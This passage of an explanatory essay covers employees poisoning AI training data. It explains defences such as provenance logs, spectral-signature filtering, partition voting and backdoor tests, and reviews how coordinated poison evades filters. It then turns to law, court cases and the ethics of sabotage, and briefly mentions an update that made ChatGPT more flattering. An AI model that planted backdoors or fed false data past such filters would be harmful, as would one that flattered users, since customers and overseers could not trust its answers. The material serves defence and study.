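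Much of the advice concerns provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from and who has changed it. The agencies recommend a log that people can add to but not rewrite. Whoever changes a document signs the new version digitally, and the old version stays in the database. Before each training run, software verifies the database's certificate. If the check fails, the company should cancel the run and look for changes.

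If an employee changes an energy company's hardship deadline from 60 days to 10, a change log records both numbers, the time of the change and the account that made it. Without a log, a colleague who notices the error can correct it but can't easily find out what else the same person changed.

A signature doesn't guarantee that a page is accurate, though. If the employee had permission to edit the page, the signature is valid and the false deadline passes every check. The agencies acknowledge the same limitation in content credentials, which attach a history of origin and edits to a media file. Signatures keep unauthorized people out of the database and make sabotage riskier for authorized users.

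Access rights can solve part of the remaining problem. Most support agents need to read the hardship page but very few need to change it, so the company can limit editing to those few and require a second person to approve each change. The approval will be a formality, however, if only one employee understands hardship exceptions.

NSA, CISA and FBI want companies to protect user feedback as carefully as other training data. Attacks on real products show why, and NIST (2025), the American standards institute, describes several in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In 2016 Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than 24 hours, and at about the same time attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Both systems kept learning from whatever came in. A company that collects feedback for a month and reads a sample before training on it has time to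 notice a problem.

Gartner (2026) predicts that by 2028 half of all organisations will stop trusting their data by default. It attributes this to unverified AI-generated data, not sabotage.

### Counting copies before deleting them

In the next step, cleaning, deduplication thins out false conversations copied from one template, but it does the same to honest ones. If 20 agents paste the official sentence about the 60-day deadline, cleaning may leave only one of the 20 near-copies. Two false conversations with different wording would then outnumber it. For web data, the agencies suggest the opposite approach, which is to trust a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. A company can do both if, before deleting the copies, it records how many independent sources contain a statement.

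The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend adding enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples. This works against general degradation but is a poor defense against a backdoor, which unrelated clean data barely weakens.

Some filters test how each training example affects the model. NIST describes an early one that adds a single example to the training data and rejects that example if the model becomes less accurate. This takes so many training runs that it is practical only for small models. A false answer about a rare subject would usually pass anyway, because a general accuracy test has few if any questions on that subject.

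### Spectral signatures

Other filters look for outliers, examples that differ from the rest. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) looks for them in the trained model's representations, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes from each input and uses to decide on an answer. If a trigger reliably predicts the label, training makes the trigger stand out in the representation, even when it is a single pixel that no one would notice in the picture.

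The method works like this:

1. Train a model on all the data, including any false examples.
2. Take all the examples with one label and record the model's representation R of each.
3. Calculate the average representation, R̄, and subtract it from each one.
4. Find the direction v in which the results are most spread out.
5. Give example i the score τᵢ = ((Rᵢ − R̄) · v)², which is its squared distance from the average along that direction.
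6. Remove the examples with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the largest number of false examples expected.
7. Do the same for the other labels, then train a new model from scratch on what remains.

Suppose 100 messages have the label "complaint" and five of them are false. Along the direction v, the 95 honest messages lie between −1 and 1 and average 0, while the false ones all lie at 6. The overall average is 0.3. An honest message scores at most (−1 − 0.3)² = 1.7, and each false one scores (6 − 0.3)² = 32. Removing the seven messages with the highest scores therefore removes all five false messages and two honest ones.

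Tran and colleagues tested this filter on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten categories. In one run they added 250 pictures of aeroplanes, each with a small mark and the false label "bird". The trained model classified 74.2% of marked aeroplanes as birds. The filter missed 57 of the 250, but retraining after filtering reduced that rate to 2%, close to the 1.2% of a model trained without the false pictures. The filter missed seven in a run with 500 false pictures, and none in many other runs.

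The method produces many false alarms. The company doesn't know which label is affected, so it has to remove 375 pictures from each of the ten, or 3,750 in total. At least 3,500 of these are legitimate, which is 7% of the whole set. Removing them did not noticeably reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 pictures for each label. But the energy company might have only two legitimate conversations about medical equipment at home, and these could well be among the first removed because they are unlike the rest. A chatbot's training conversations also have no labels, so the company would first have to sort them by subject.

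Small attacks are harder to find than large ones. Tran and colleagues prove that the two groups can be separated if

(distance between their averages)² ≥ 6σ² / ε

where ε is the share of false examples and σ limits how widely each group scatters. If 5% of the examples are false, the averages have to be 11σ apart. If 0.1% are false, the figure is 77σ. This is a sufficient condition with somewhat arbitrary constants, and the method may work with much less. But it does show why a filter that finds 250 false pictures among 5,000 can miss five.

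### How filters fail

False examples that resemble honest ones can defeat the method entirely. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested it on 800 pictures, 100 of them poisoned. The researchers specified which category to search and set the filter to flag 135 pictures. For most pairs of categories, it caught none of the poisoned pictures and wrongly flagged 135 of the 700 honest ones (19%). According to NIST, the method also failed against some attacks on malware detectors.

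Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, explain more generally why filters fail. They tested five kinds, including filters that remove examples far from the average for their label, examples that a model trained on all the data fits badly, and examples far from their nearest neighbours. False examples can evade the last kind if they are placed close together, because they are then each other's neighbours. Against the less sensitive filters, Koh and colleagues had a computer search for the most damaging examples that the filter's rules would allow. When 3% of the data was poisoned, the error rate rose from 3% to 24% for a spam detector and from 12% to 29% for a program that judges film reviews.

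Filtering relies on harmful examples looking unusual. That is a reasonable assumption for accidents, such as a broken sensor or a careless annotator, which happen independently of each other. But an attacker can coordinate the false examples so that they look normal by whatever measure the filter uses. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl et al., 2021) argues that this is true of every measure of anomaly.

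However, the attackers in Koh and colleagues' experiments had large advantages, because they knew the honest data, the test questions and the training procedure, and the models were simple linear classifiers. None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past the filters. An angry employee who didn't use a computer to search for harmful data might therefore do less damage than these numbers suggest, at least when trying to make the model worse overall.

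An employee who wants to plant a single false fact doesn't need to search for examples that evade a filter. A conversation that gives a deadline as 10 days instead of 60 differs from an accurate one only in that number, so a filter has almost nothing unusual to detect. Koh and colleagues studied only automatic filters and note that a human expert might spot what a filter misses.

Detection rates published in 2025 and 2026 depend heavily on what the filter is designed to detect. LightShed detected nearly every Nightshade image, while the best text filter in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* probably caught fewer than 40% of the poisoned examples and wrongly flagged about 1.2% of the clean ones.

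Even with that low false-alarm rate, if the energy company ran the text filter on 100,000 conversations, 20 of them false, it would flag about 1,200 honest conversations. It would also flag eight of the false ones and miss the other 12. A reviewer would have to read about 150 flagged conversations for each false one found.

### A hundred models and a vote

A company can train a model in a way that limits how much each false example can affect it, instead of trying to find every one. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) does this by dividing up the data.

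Suppose the energy company wants to sort incoming messages into complaints and questions. A program calculates a number from the content of each training example and uses it to assign the example to one of 100 parts. The company trains a separate model on each part. When a new message arrives, the 100 models vote on its label, with 70 votes for complaint and 30 for question.

Each false example added to the data lands in a single part, so it can influence only one model and change only one vote. A changed vote takes one from the 70 and adds one to the 30, which shrinks the lead by two:

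(70 − 30) / 2 = 20

After 20 false examples, each in a different part, the vote is 50 to 50. If the company counts ties as questions, those 20 examples overturn the result. If it counts ties as complaints, overturning the result takes 21.

This guarantee holds no matter how cleverly somebody wrote the false examples, and whether or not they contain a trigger. No filter offers a guarantee like it. The calculation also assumes the worst case, in which one false example is enough to change a model's vote, so a real attack would often need more false examples.

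Altering an existing example can affect two votes, because the new content may put the example in a different part, so that one model loses an honest example and another gains a false one. Ten or eleven altered examples could therefore be enough. Levine and Feizi have a variant that defends against attackers who can change only labels. It ignores the label when assigning examples to parts, so each change again affects only one vote.

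The guarantees can be very small. On CIFAR-10, the method protected at least half of the test pictures against nine added or removed training examples. That is 0.018% of the 50,000 training examples, slightly less than the share that one agent supplies in a workforce of 5,000. On handwritten digits, a much easier task, it protected at least half of the test pictures against more than 500 such changes.

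The other drawback is computing time, because 100 models have to answer every question. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, reduce it by making each model narrower. They divided about 1.3 million pictures among 16 small models, which took 2.9 hours to train, compared with 5.3 hours for one large model. But the 16 models then needed 119 seconds to process 50,000 pictures, while the single model needed 15. Sixteen models also can't guarantee much, since changing eight or nine votes overturns even a unanimous result.

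The method works poorly for large language models. If 100 models each write a different reply to the same customer, no reply has a majority. The models could vote on each word instead, but even models trained on clean data would often choose different words, and the company would have to run all 100 for every word. To cover poisoned pre-training data as well, a developer would need to pre-train each model separately on a hundredth of the text. Accuracy would fall most on rare subjects. If the data includes 20 clean conversations about hardship, at least 80 of the 100 models would be trained on none of them, and their votes on the subject would be guesses.

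Geiping and colleagues propose another way of training, in which the developer deliberately attacks the model. At each step, the program alters part of the batch as an attacker would and trains the model to give the right answers anyway. They report that this reduces accuracy less than differential privacy does. But the method relies on a limit on how far an attacker can alter an example. Such a limit makes sense for images with slightly changed pixels, but less so for text, where a small edit such as a false deadline can greatly change what a sentence means.

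### Testing the finished model

The usual accuracy tests detect a general decline in performance, but NIST calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against". It also cites an impossibility result for defending against attacks on a whole group of similar cases, such as all questions about hardship.

A random test can easily miss them. If one customer question in 1,000 concerns the hardship deadline, the chance that a sample of 500 questions includes none is

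0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 61%

The company does better with a fixed list of questions that covers every rule, including those customers rarely ask about. Staff write the list from the official policies and keep it separate from the training data, so that someone who corrupts one can't easily change the other to match.

It can then put the same questions to the old assistant and the new one, and have someone read the answers that differ. Language models vary their wording, so the comparison should focus on facts such as deadlines and amounts. If the old assistant answers 60 days and the new one 10, either the policy has changed or something is wrong, and the official page's change log shows which.

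A company that compares versions of a model only by their overall scores may choose a poisoned one. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), a study of models that process code, found that existing attacks could mislead developers into preferring the poisoned model. Every attack it tested succeeded 100% of the time, even when only 1% of the data was poisoned.

As a rule of thumb, NSA, CISA and FBI suggest that a gradual change in a model's behaviour probably means the world has changed since training, while a sudden change is more likely to be an attack. This fits an outsider who wants quick results better than it fits a worker. A worker who falsifies a few conversations a week would cause a gradual change, and a legitimate policy change can alter the assistant's answers overnight.

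Backdoors need different tests because ordinary test questions won't contain the trigger. Some methods try to reconstruct the trigger by searching for a pattern that reliably changes the model's answers. Others train a second model to recognize backdoored ones, which can require training thousands of example models first. NIST notes that most of these methods were built for image classifiers with a fixed trigger. It also cites research showing that, without assumptions about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary pattern in the data. For example, a model that switches to German whenever a message contains a certain product name may have a backdoor, or it may have learned the pattern from training data about a product that sells well in Germany.

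### Finding the cause and going back

When someone finds a false answer, the company needs to find its source. If the assistant retrieves documents, the source is easy to find as long as the software records which page it used. For a trained model, the company can search the training data for the false statement. Researchers have also developed methods, which NIST calls poison forensics, that trace a bad answer to the training examples behind it.

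A company with a small model can also find the source by retraining the model on different parts of the data. Suppose one of 5,000 agents supplied all the false examples. The company trains a model on half of the agents' conversations, checks whether the error appears, and then splits whichever half is responsible. It needs about 13 rounds, because 2¹³ = 8,192. This works only if the error appears reliably whenever that agent's data is included. It identifies the account that supplied the examples but can't show whether the agent acted deliberately or misread the policy.

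The quickest remedy is to restore the previous version, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT in about a day. That helps only if the previous version is clean. Suppose the employee changed the hardship page in March and the company trained new models in April, July and October. Replacing the October model with the July one wouldn't help, because both were trained after the change. The company needs a model or a copy of the data from before March, and it needs the change log to find out when the page was changed.

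After that it can train again without the false examples. It should also leave out the conversations in which the assistant repeated the false deadline.

Repairing the model without retraining it from scratch is riskier. One approach removes the parts of the network that are inactive on clean examples, in the hope that they contain the backdoor, and then fine-tunes the rest. Geiping and colleagues warn that this can also remove useful parts, and that the fine-tuning works only with a lot of trustworthy data. After a break-in, a company may not know which of its data it can trust.

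NIST also suggests assuming the model might be wrong and designing the application so that the model's errors do less damage. The energy company could have its software insert deadlines from a short, checked table instead of relying on the assistant to generate them.

### What a laboratory and an ordinary company can afford

Whether people can read all the training data depends mostly on how much there is. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens of training text. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, reading that would take one person about 275,000 working years. If the energy company fine-tunes a small model on 1,000 conversations of 500 words each, an employee can read all of them in about 33 hours.

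| Defence | AI laboratory, pre-training data | Company fine-tuning a small model on staff documents |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing who wrote each item | Rarely possible for web pages | Possible for nearly everything |
| Having people read the data | Tiny samples only | All of a small set, a sample of a large one |
| Removing duplicates | Yes | Yes, but it should count sources first |
| Filtering outliers | Yes, but nobody can check all the alarms | Yes, but rare honest cases are at risk |
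| A hundred models that vote | No | For sorting messages, not for writing replies |
| Searching for backdoors | Possible with specialists, but unreliable | Seldom |
| Training again after an error | Weeks or months, at great expense | Usually quick, from the same starting model |

A laboratory can protect the data for its later training stages more thoroughly, because these datasets are much smaller and come from annotators it can trace, at least through its contractors. It can also fund research into what happens inside a model, which NIST mentions as a possible way to find backdoors.

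A company's best defences are routine measures such as restricting who can edit the data, having someone who knows the work review it, keeping old versions, and testing the model on rare cases. These measures take staff time, which may be scarce in a department that expects layoffs, and the people best able to check the data are sometimes those who fear for their jobs.

If the company hires an outside firm to do the fine-tuning, it loses part of this advantage. Cinà and colleagues describe this arrangement as a separate risk, because the firm controls the whole training process. Testing the finished model's accuracy on data the firm hasn't seen won't reveal a backdoor, because a backdoor leaves that accuracy unchanged.

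### What providers tell their customers

Even a careful company starts from a model that somebody else pre-trained on data the company can't see. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise customers to be cautious with any model whose developer gives no assurances about its data, and to strongly consider asking for formal certification that the model is free from *known* compromised data. A provider that has never looked for poisoned data could honestly sign such a certificate, because it doesn't know of any.

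The agencies write that providers would ideally also be able to describe their filters and supply evidence, such as test results, that the filters work. But they say that prescribing exact methods for filtering data on this scale is currently impractical, and they call the whole task a "best-effort endeavor". Two providers could therefore do very different amounts of work and both claim to have done their best.

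Users could see for themselves that an update had made ChatGPT more flattering, but they couldn't check OpenAI's explanation, because only OpenAI has the user votes, the weights of the different signals and the models it compared.

If a provider reports that its filter removed 95% of the poisoned examples in a test, the figure applies only to the kind of poison tested. Koh and colleagues' attacks got past filters that had stopped every older attack the researchers tried. Customers can't repeat the filter test because they never get to use the filter, though they can repeat tests of the model's behaviour. An outside auditor with access could, for instance, add harmless marked examples to the raw data, much as companies mix gold questions into annotators' work, and count how many reach the training set.

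## Whether sabotage is lawful or justified, and what employers can do about its causes

American courts have convicted insiders for damaging systems they were authorized to use. A law against hacking may therefore apply to an employee who puts false data into an AI system, even though the employer has usually supplied the password and asked for the data.

### Permission to enter data

The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (govinfo, *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*). Under the act, it is a crime to knowingly send information, code or a command and thereby intentionally cause damage "without authorization" to a protected computer. Protected computers include those used in interstate or foreign commerce, which means practically every company computer with an internet connection. Damage is any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program,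 a system or information.

An employee who changes the energy company's hardship deadline from 60 days to 10 seems to meet most of this definition. Authorization is the difficult part, because the company has allowed that employee to edit the page.

A federal appeals court faced a similar difficulty in *United States of America v. Michael Thomas* (Costa, 2017). Thomas was an IT manager with full access to the systems of ClickMotive, a software and web-hosting company. After the company fired a friend of his, he spent a weekend deleting 625 files of backup history, removing pages from the internal handbook and entering false contact details for colleagues so that they would not receive automatic warnings. Repairing the damage cost more than $130,000. Thomas argued that he had authorization to cause damage because his job included deleting data and taking systems offline.

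The court disagreed. In this part of the Act, "without authorization" describes the damage and not the access, so an employee is guilty if the employer had not permitted "that particular act of damage". Costa suggests judging what an employer has permitted by the "expected norms of intended use". The trial court counted the four months Thomas had already spent in detention as his prison sentence, added three years of supervised release and ordered him to pay $131,391.21.

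By the same reasoning, permission to edit a page doesn't include permission to falsify it. Thomas's false contact details closely resemble a false deadline, because in both cases someone with legitimate access enters plausible information that they know is wrong. But Thomas disputed only the authorization, so the court assumed that "damage" had the broad meaning he gave it, while noting that some other courts require a negative effect on the system. A prosecutor could argue that one false conversation impairs the integrity of a training set, and the defence could answer that the assistant works exactly as well as before.

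The Act also punishes reckless and accidental damage, but only by people who had no authorization to access the computer, so an annotator with a valid account who labels a batch without reading it does not commit those offences. Someone who refuses to supply data sends nothing that could damage the company's data. Replacing a useful skill file with an empty one arguably impairs that data, but submitting a vague new file destroys nothing the company had, though it may break the employment contract.

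A first offence carries up to ten years in prison if it causes at least $5,000 of loss within a year, or certain other harms such as physical injury or interference with someone's medical care. Otherwise the maximum is usually one year. Loss includes the cost of investigating the offence and restoring data, so a company whose engineers cost $100 an hour reaches the threshold after 50 hours of searching for false examples. The company can also sue for that loss within two years.

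Intent may be harder to prove than loss, because an annotator who reverses every tenth choice between two chatbot answers leaves no evidence comparable to that against Thomas. Thomas told the FBI that he was frustrated and wanted to make the job harder for whoever replaced him. He had also used a colleague's credentials to enter the office, and he fled to Brazil two days before a grand jury met.

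### Protest, slowdowns and sabotage

The National Labor Relations Act protects American employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. Meta employees who protested against the recording of their mouse movements cited this law, according to Engadget's *Meta employees are protesting the company's mouse tracking program*. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court protected seven workers who had walked out of a bitterly cold machine shop without first making a specific demand. The Court also said that the Act does not protect conduct that is unlawful, violent or in breach of contract. The Act does not protect employees who agree to falsify training data, even though they are acting together.

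It doesn't protect a slowdown either. In *Elk Lumber* (1950), an employer replaced piece rates with an hourly wage that paid its railway car loaders less, and they reduced their output to what they thought the new wage was worth. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, allowed the company to dismiss them because employees can't stay on the payroll while setting their own terms of work. The loaders did almost exactly what the CGT had advised in 1897, which was to give bad work for bad pay.

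A data strike could put workers' jobs at greater risk than a full walkout, even though it is the milder action. If the energy company's support agents all walk out over its plans for AI, the law generally protects them from dismissal for striking, although the company may hire permanent replacements. If they keep answering customers and refuse only to correct the assistant, the Board may regard this as a partial strike and leave them unprotected.

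The Act does not protect many of the people who could falsify data. It excludes supervisors, and half of Writer's "employees" were managers. It also excludes independent contractors, and many annotation platforms classify their workers as contractors.

### Britain, China and the European Union

British law seems to cover the entry of false data better than the American statute does. Section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies to people who knowingly do something unauthorised to a computer, if they intend to impair "the reliability" of data or are reckless about whether they will. The maximum sentence is ten years. An act is unauthorised if the person doing it lacks the consent of someone entitled to decide whether it may happen. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager had sent his former employer about five million emails. The High Court held that a company that accepts email does not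 thereby consent to messages meant to disrupt its system. By the same reasoning, a company that accepts corrections from its staff presumably doesn't consent to false ones.

After a valid ballot and notice to the employer, members of a British union can take industrial action short of a strike with protection against dismissal. This could include openly refusing to correct an AI assistant's mistakes, though the employer may withhold pay for work they don't do. An American union may not have this lawful option.

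In China, Article 286 of the Criminal Law makes it a crime to delete, alter or add data in a computer system without permission if the consequences are serious. Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) describes Beijing's first criminal case over the destruction of AI models. A technology company had told an engineer, Wang, to move his files to new servers and stop using the old ones. In September 2024 he logged in to the old servers anyway and ran a command that deleted another department's files. It erased 89 terabytes of training material and models before administrators stopped it 17 hours later. Wang was sentenced to five years and ten months in prison and had to pay 204,000 yuan.

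Wang said he thought the files were useless. Prosecutors found that he had promised to let an acquaintance use the company's computing resources and was making room for that person's model. OECD's *Engineer Deliberately Deletes 89TB of AI Data, Halting Company Projects* (2026) also says he wanted the server space for personal use, and nothing suggests that he was afraid of AI.

The law is easy to apply when someone deletes 89 terabytes of data, but harder to apply when someone falsifies a few training examples. *大模型刑事风险的数据犯罪规制模式*, an article in a Beijing Institute of Technology journal, argues that it can be unclear which offence applies to crimes involving large models, and proposes a new offence of illegally processing data.

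Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take appropriate measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data, and it mentions data poisoning by name. Systems for recruiting or monitoring staff count as high-risk, but an assistant that drafts replies to customers usually would not. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

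### The intern and the developer

No court seems to have ruled on a worker who poisoned data to avoid being replaced by AI. The two closest cases involve an intern who disrupted a model's training and a programmer who sabotaged his employer after losing part of his role.

The intern, Tian Keyu, was a doctoral student working at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. 聯合新聞網's *實習生惡意攻擊且無悔意 字節跳動求償3600萬* quotes a notice in which the company accuses him of writing and altering code in June and July 2024 to attack a research project's training runs, because he was unhappy with how the team divided its resources. ByteDance dismissed him that August. He denied responsibility, blamed another intern and complained to the police about false rumours.

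ByteDance then sued the former intern for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), 20,000 yuan for expenses and a public apology, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). Insurance Journal (2024) notes that suing an intern, and for so much money, is unusual in China. ByteDance called rumours of losses of more than $10 million exaggerated, and said the attack had affected one research project and none of its official projects or online services.

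The court found a breach of contract. It ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan, a sixteenth of what ByteDance had demanded, and to forfeit all his wages, according to 聯合新聞網's *因「嚴重違規」遭解僱…字節跳動前實習生設實驗室 獲注資3000萬美元*.

Tian has since admitted to Bloomberg that he acted wrongly, but two summaries of the interview disagree about his reasons. IT Home, a Chinese technology site, reports that he shut down another intern's program to free computing power for other researchers, and that he described this as an eye for an eye. The Hong Kong newspaper am730 reports that he thought the other project was less valuable than his own and wanted the computing power for himself. Both versions describe a quarrel over resources. Tian now runs an AI start-up valued at $200 million, so he does not seem to be a worker who wants AI to fail.

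ByteDance accused him of tampering with code, not of supplying false examples, although people online called the attack "poisoning". The case still shows that an employer can use contract law against someone who disrupts training, even without a criminal conviction.

Davis Lu had worked as a software developer for an Ohio-based company since 2007. The Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced* says that he began to sabotage its systems after a 2018 reorganisation reduced his responsibilities and access. His code crashed servers and deleted colleagues' profile files. He also wrote a program that would lock out every user if the company disabled his account, and named it "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory". It activated in September 2019, when the company put him on leave and asked for his laptop,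 and thousands of users around the world were unable to work normally.

A jury convicted Lu in March 2025 of intentionally damaging protected computers, and he received four years in prison. His motive was closer than Tian's to fear of losing a job. The press release doesn't quote an explanation from him, but he would have had no reason to write a program that ran when his account was removed unless he expected to lose it. However, he was not competing with an AI system, and he planted code instead of false data.

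Both men also had technical access that a support agent or an annotator lacks, so their cases are weak evidence of how a court would treat someone who rated good answers as bad.

### Whether it can be justified

The moral case for sabotage usually begins with consent. Meta's employees could not opt out of the recordings used to train its agents. Song Xiaoran, a Beijing lawyer cited by Caixin Global, says that training AI on employees' data goes beyond ordinary personnel management and requires their explicit permission. Workers whose employer records their skills without asking can argue that spoiling the record is a form of self-defence.

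Critics can reply that wages already pay for the work, including its written results. That argument is fair for a code review or a customer conversation, which the employer would have kept anyway, but weaker for an AI copy of the worker. A programmer hired in 2019 could not have bargained over such a copy because nobody was offering to make one then.

Even so, a worker's lack of consent is a much better reason to withhold the data than to falsify it. Someone who hasn't agreed to hand over a document can refuse to write it. Falsifying it can harm customers who have taken nothing from the worker. For example, a customer who is told that a 60-day deadline is 10 days may lose help with an energy bill.

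Vincent and colleagues include data poisoning among their data levers, but they call it inherently deceptive and warn about its effects on others. A campaign against a company could damage a system that supports medical decisions or makes technology accessible to disabled people. They also point out that the people best placed to poison data are those with technical skills, who are already relatively privileged. Withholding data raises the fewest legal and ethical problems of the actions they compare.

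A worker who believes an AI assistant is poor can record its real mistakes instead of sabotaging its trial. Twenty accurate reports of wrong answers could end the trial as effectively as twenty false ones, and they would also help the company decide correctly if the assistant turned out to be good. A defender of sabotage might argue that the employer is also about to harm customers by replacing experienced staff with a poor assistant, and that some customers would be better off if a spoiled trial stopped this. But sabotage is necessary only when honest reports would not be bad enough to stop the project, and in that case the argument about protecting customers fails.

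Another defence comes from the history of machine-breaking. In *The Machine Breakers* (1952), the historian Eric Hobsbawm called some of these attacks "collective bargaining by riot". The Luddites could not legally form a union to demand better wages, and they could put pressure on employers by damaging machines. By this standard, sabotage is more defensible when workers have fewer lawful ways to press their demands.

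Critics of sabotage can point out that most employees today have the right to form unions and strike. Defenders can answer that this right is less useful than it seems, because contractors often lack it and many executives plan to lay off staff who won't use AI. In the union survey cited by Lee, only 26.7% of workers in the Korean games industry said that employers and staff were holding formal talks about AI.

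Critics can also object to the comparison with the Luddites, who sent letters with demands, so a manufacturer knew what he had to change to save his knitting frames. Secret falsification comes with no demand, so it is difficult to call it bargaining, even if the employer deserves the pressure.

Fear of retaliation is a good reason to judge a worker less harshly, but the false deadline harms the customer just as much. The case for sabotage is strongest when a worker withholds knowledge that the employer wanted to take without permission, and very weak when somebody else acts on the false information.

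### Notice, bargaining and job security

Employers can try to prevent sabotage by making staff less afraid of what AI will do to them. On 27 November 2026, the Korean Metal Workers' Union signed an agreement with the industry's employers that gives workers a say before companies adopt AI. Lee reports that a company must notify the union before it introduces AI into members' work processes or personnel management. If the union asks, the two sides jointly examine the effects on jobs and working conditions. The company may introduce the system only after both sides agree on measures for employment, training, safety and personal data.

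This goes much further than consultation, because the union can delay a system by withholding its consent. It also gives workers an open way to stop a bad project, which removes one of the main arguments for stopping it in secret. The agreement is too recent for anyone to know whether it reduces sabotage, and it does not guarantee that every job will survive.

Under the EU's AI Act, employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at the workplace, but the relevant article does not require their agreement.

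Courts can also make replacement more expensive. Xinhua's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* describes Zhou, who joined a technology company in Hangzhou in 2022. He earned 25,000 yuan a month matching users' questions with language models and filtering out illegal or private content. When language models took over his work, the company offered him a lower position at 15,000 yuan. He refused, and the company dismissed him and offered 311,695 yuan in compensation.

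Chinese law lets an employer end a contract after a "major change in the objective circumstances", such as a merger or relocation. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court decided that adopting AI was not such a change in this case. It also found that the 40% pay cut the company offered was unreasonable, and that the company had not shown the contract was impossible to perform. Caixin Global reports an award of 261,000 yuan. This is less than the amount the company had already offered, so it was presumably added to that amount.

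A Beijing arbitration panel reached a similar result in an earlier dispute involving a map data collector. It reasoned that the employer had chosen to adopt AI to stay competitive and could not pass the risks of that choice on to its staff.

Semafor's *Chinese court says AI displacement is no excuse for firings* (2026) reports that legal scholars consider the Hangzhou decision a landmark. The decision doesn't ban replacing workers with AI. A company can still negotiate a departure or offer the worker a suitable job at a reasonable salary. The rulings give workers like Zhou some assurance that they won't bear the whole loss if the model they helped to improve takes over their work.

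Payment for training data could give workers a share of the gains. Vincent and colleagues discuss a proposal by Eric Posner and Glen Weyl for "data unions", which would negotiate payment for the people who supply data. Payment addresses the complaint that employers take workers' knowledge for nothing, but the amounts may be small. If the energy company set aside $1 million a year for its 5,000 support agents, each would get $200 on average, which few people would accept as compensation for losing their job.

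### Clear promises and threats

Gartner recommends that employers explain how each role will change, provide training suited to the job, and involve employees in designing new procedures and performance criteria. Lee reports Gartner's finding that AI use rises by up to 24% when people clearly understand their future role and are confident that their work has value.

The figure measures use, but people can use an assistant every day and still feed it false corrections, and others only pretend to use it. "Up to" refers to the largest effect, not the typical one. The finding may also partly reflect which companies can make clear promises. An employer with growing sales and no plans for layoffs will find it easier both to reassure its staff and to persuade them to try a new tool.

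Brent Dul of the recruitment company Randstad Canada says in *Are your workers actively sabotaging your AI rollout?* (Smith, 2026) that employers have to prove that AI is an investment in their workers' future. In a survey cited in the same article, only 37% of Canadian workers said their employer had given them adequate AI training. Dul thinks workers resist because they believe AI is there to replace them. This is plausible for some, but most of the people who admitted sabotage in Writer's survey did not choose that reason.

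Training also can't reassure people whose employer intends to replace them. In Writer's survey, 69% of executives said their company was already cutting staff because of AI. An honest statement about future roles at such a company would confirm workers' fears. It could still help those whose jobs are safe and give the others time to look for work, but the company would have to offer more to the people it plans to dismiss.

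Threats of dismissal have the opposite weakness, because they have least effect on people who already expect to lose their jobs. A simple calculation shows why. Let p be a worker's chance of losing the job without sabotage and p′ the chance after sabotage that nobody detects. Let d be the chance of getting caught, L the cost of an ordinary layoff and F the cost of dismissal for sabotage. A worker who thinks only about money has a reason to sabotage the system if

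(1 − d) × p′ × L + d × F < p × L

Take invented figures in which losing the job costs $30,000 either way, the chance of getting caught is 10%, and undetected sabotage lowers the risk of a layoff by five percentage points:

| Situation | Expected cost of honest work | Expected cost of sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Layoff risk of 20% | $6,000 | $7,050 |
| Layoff risk of 80% | $24,000 | $23,250 |
| Layoff risk of 80%, with $20,000 severance pay for staff who are laid off but not for saboteurs | $8,000 | $9,750 |

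The threat of dismissal is enough to deter a worker who will probably keep the job. It doesn't deter one who will probably lose the job anyway, unless that worker would also forfeit severance pay. This calculation leaves out prison, damages and harm to reputation, all of which make sabotage less attractive. It also leaves out anger, which can make people ignore the consequences altogether.

Threats may also make sabotage harder to detect. An employer that promises to dismiss everyone who resists AI will probably hear fewer objections, including accurate ones about the assistant's mistakes. Aram Arslanian, a leadership consultant, tells Smith that people who appear to comply while undermining a project are among the hardest to notice. He advises managers to talk to the roughly 60% of staff who, by his estimate, are neutral and follow others. He thinks people who only want to cause chaos probably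 shouldn't stay in the organisation. Dismissing someone for proven sabotage is easier to defend than threatening everyone who has doubts.

There seems to be no published evidence that job guarantees, consultation, payment or threats reduce sabotage. Gartner measured AI use rather than sabotage, and the consultants offer opinions. The court cases don't show how many people the prospect of prison has deterred.

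A company could test whether a job guarantee reduces sabotage by giving some randomly chosen employees a written promise of job security when it introduces an AI assistant, then comparing how much false data they and the other employees supply. But the test would have to be very large if sabotage is rare. Suppose that 1% of staff falsify data without the promise and 0.5% with it. Even if the company could identify every saboteur, it would need about 4,700 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.
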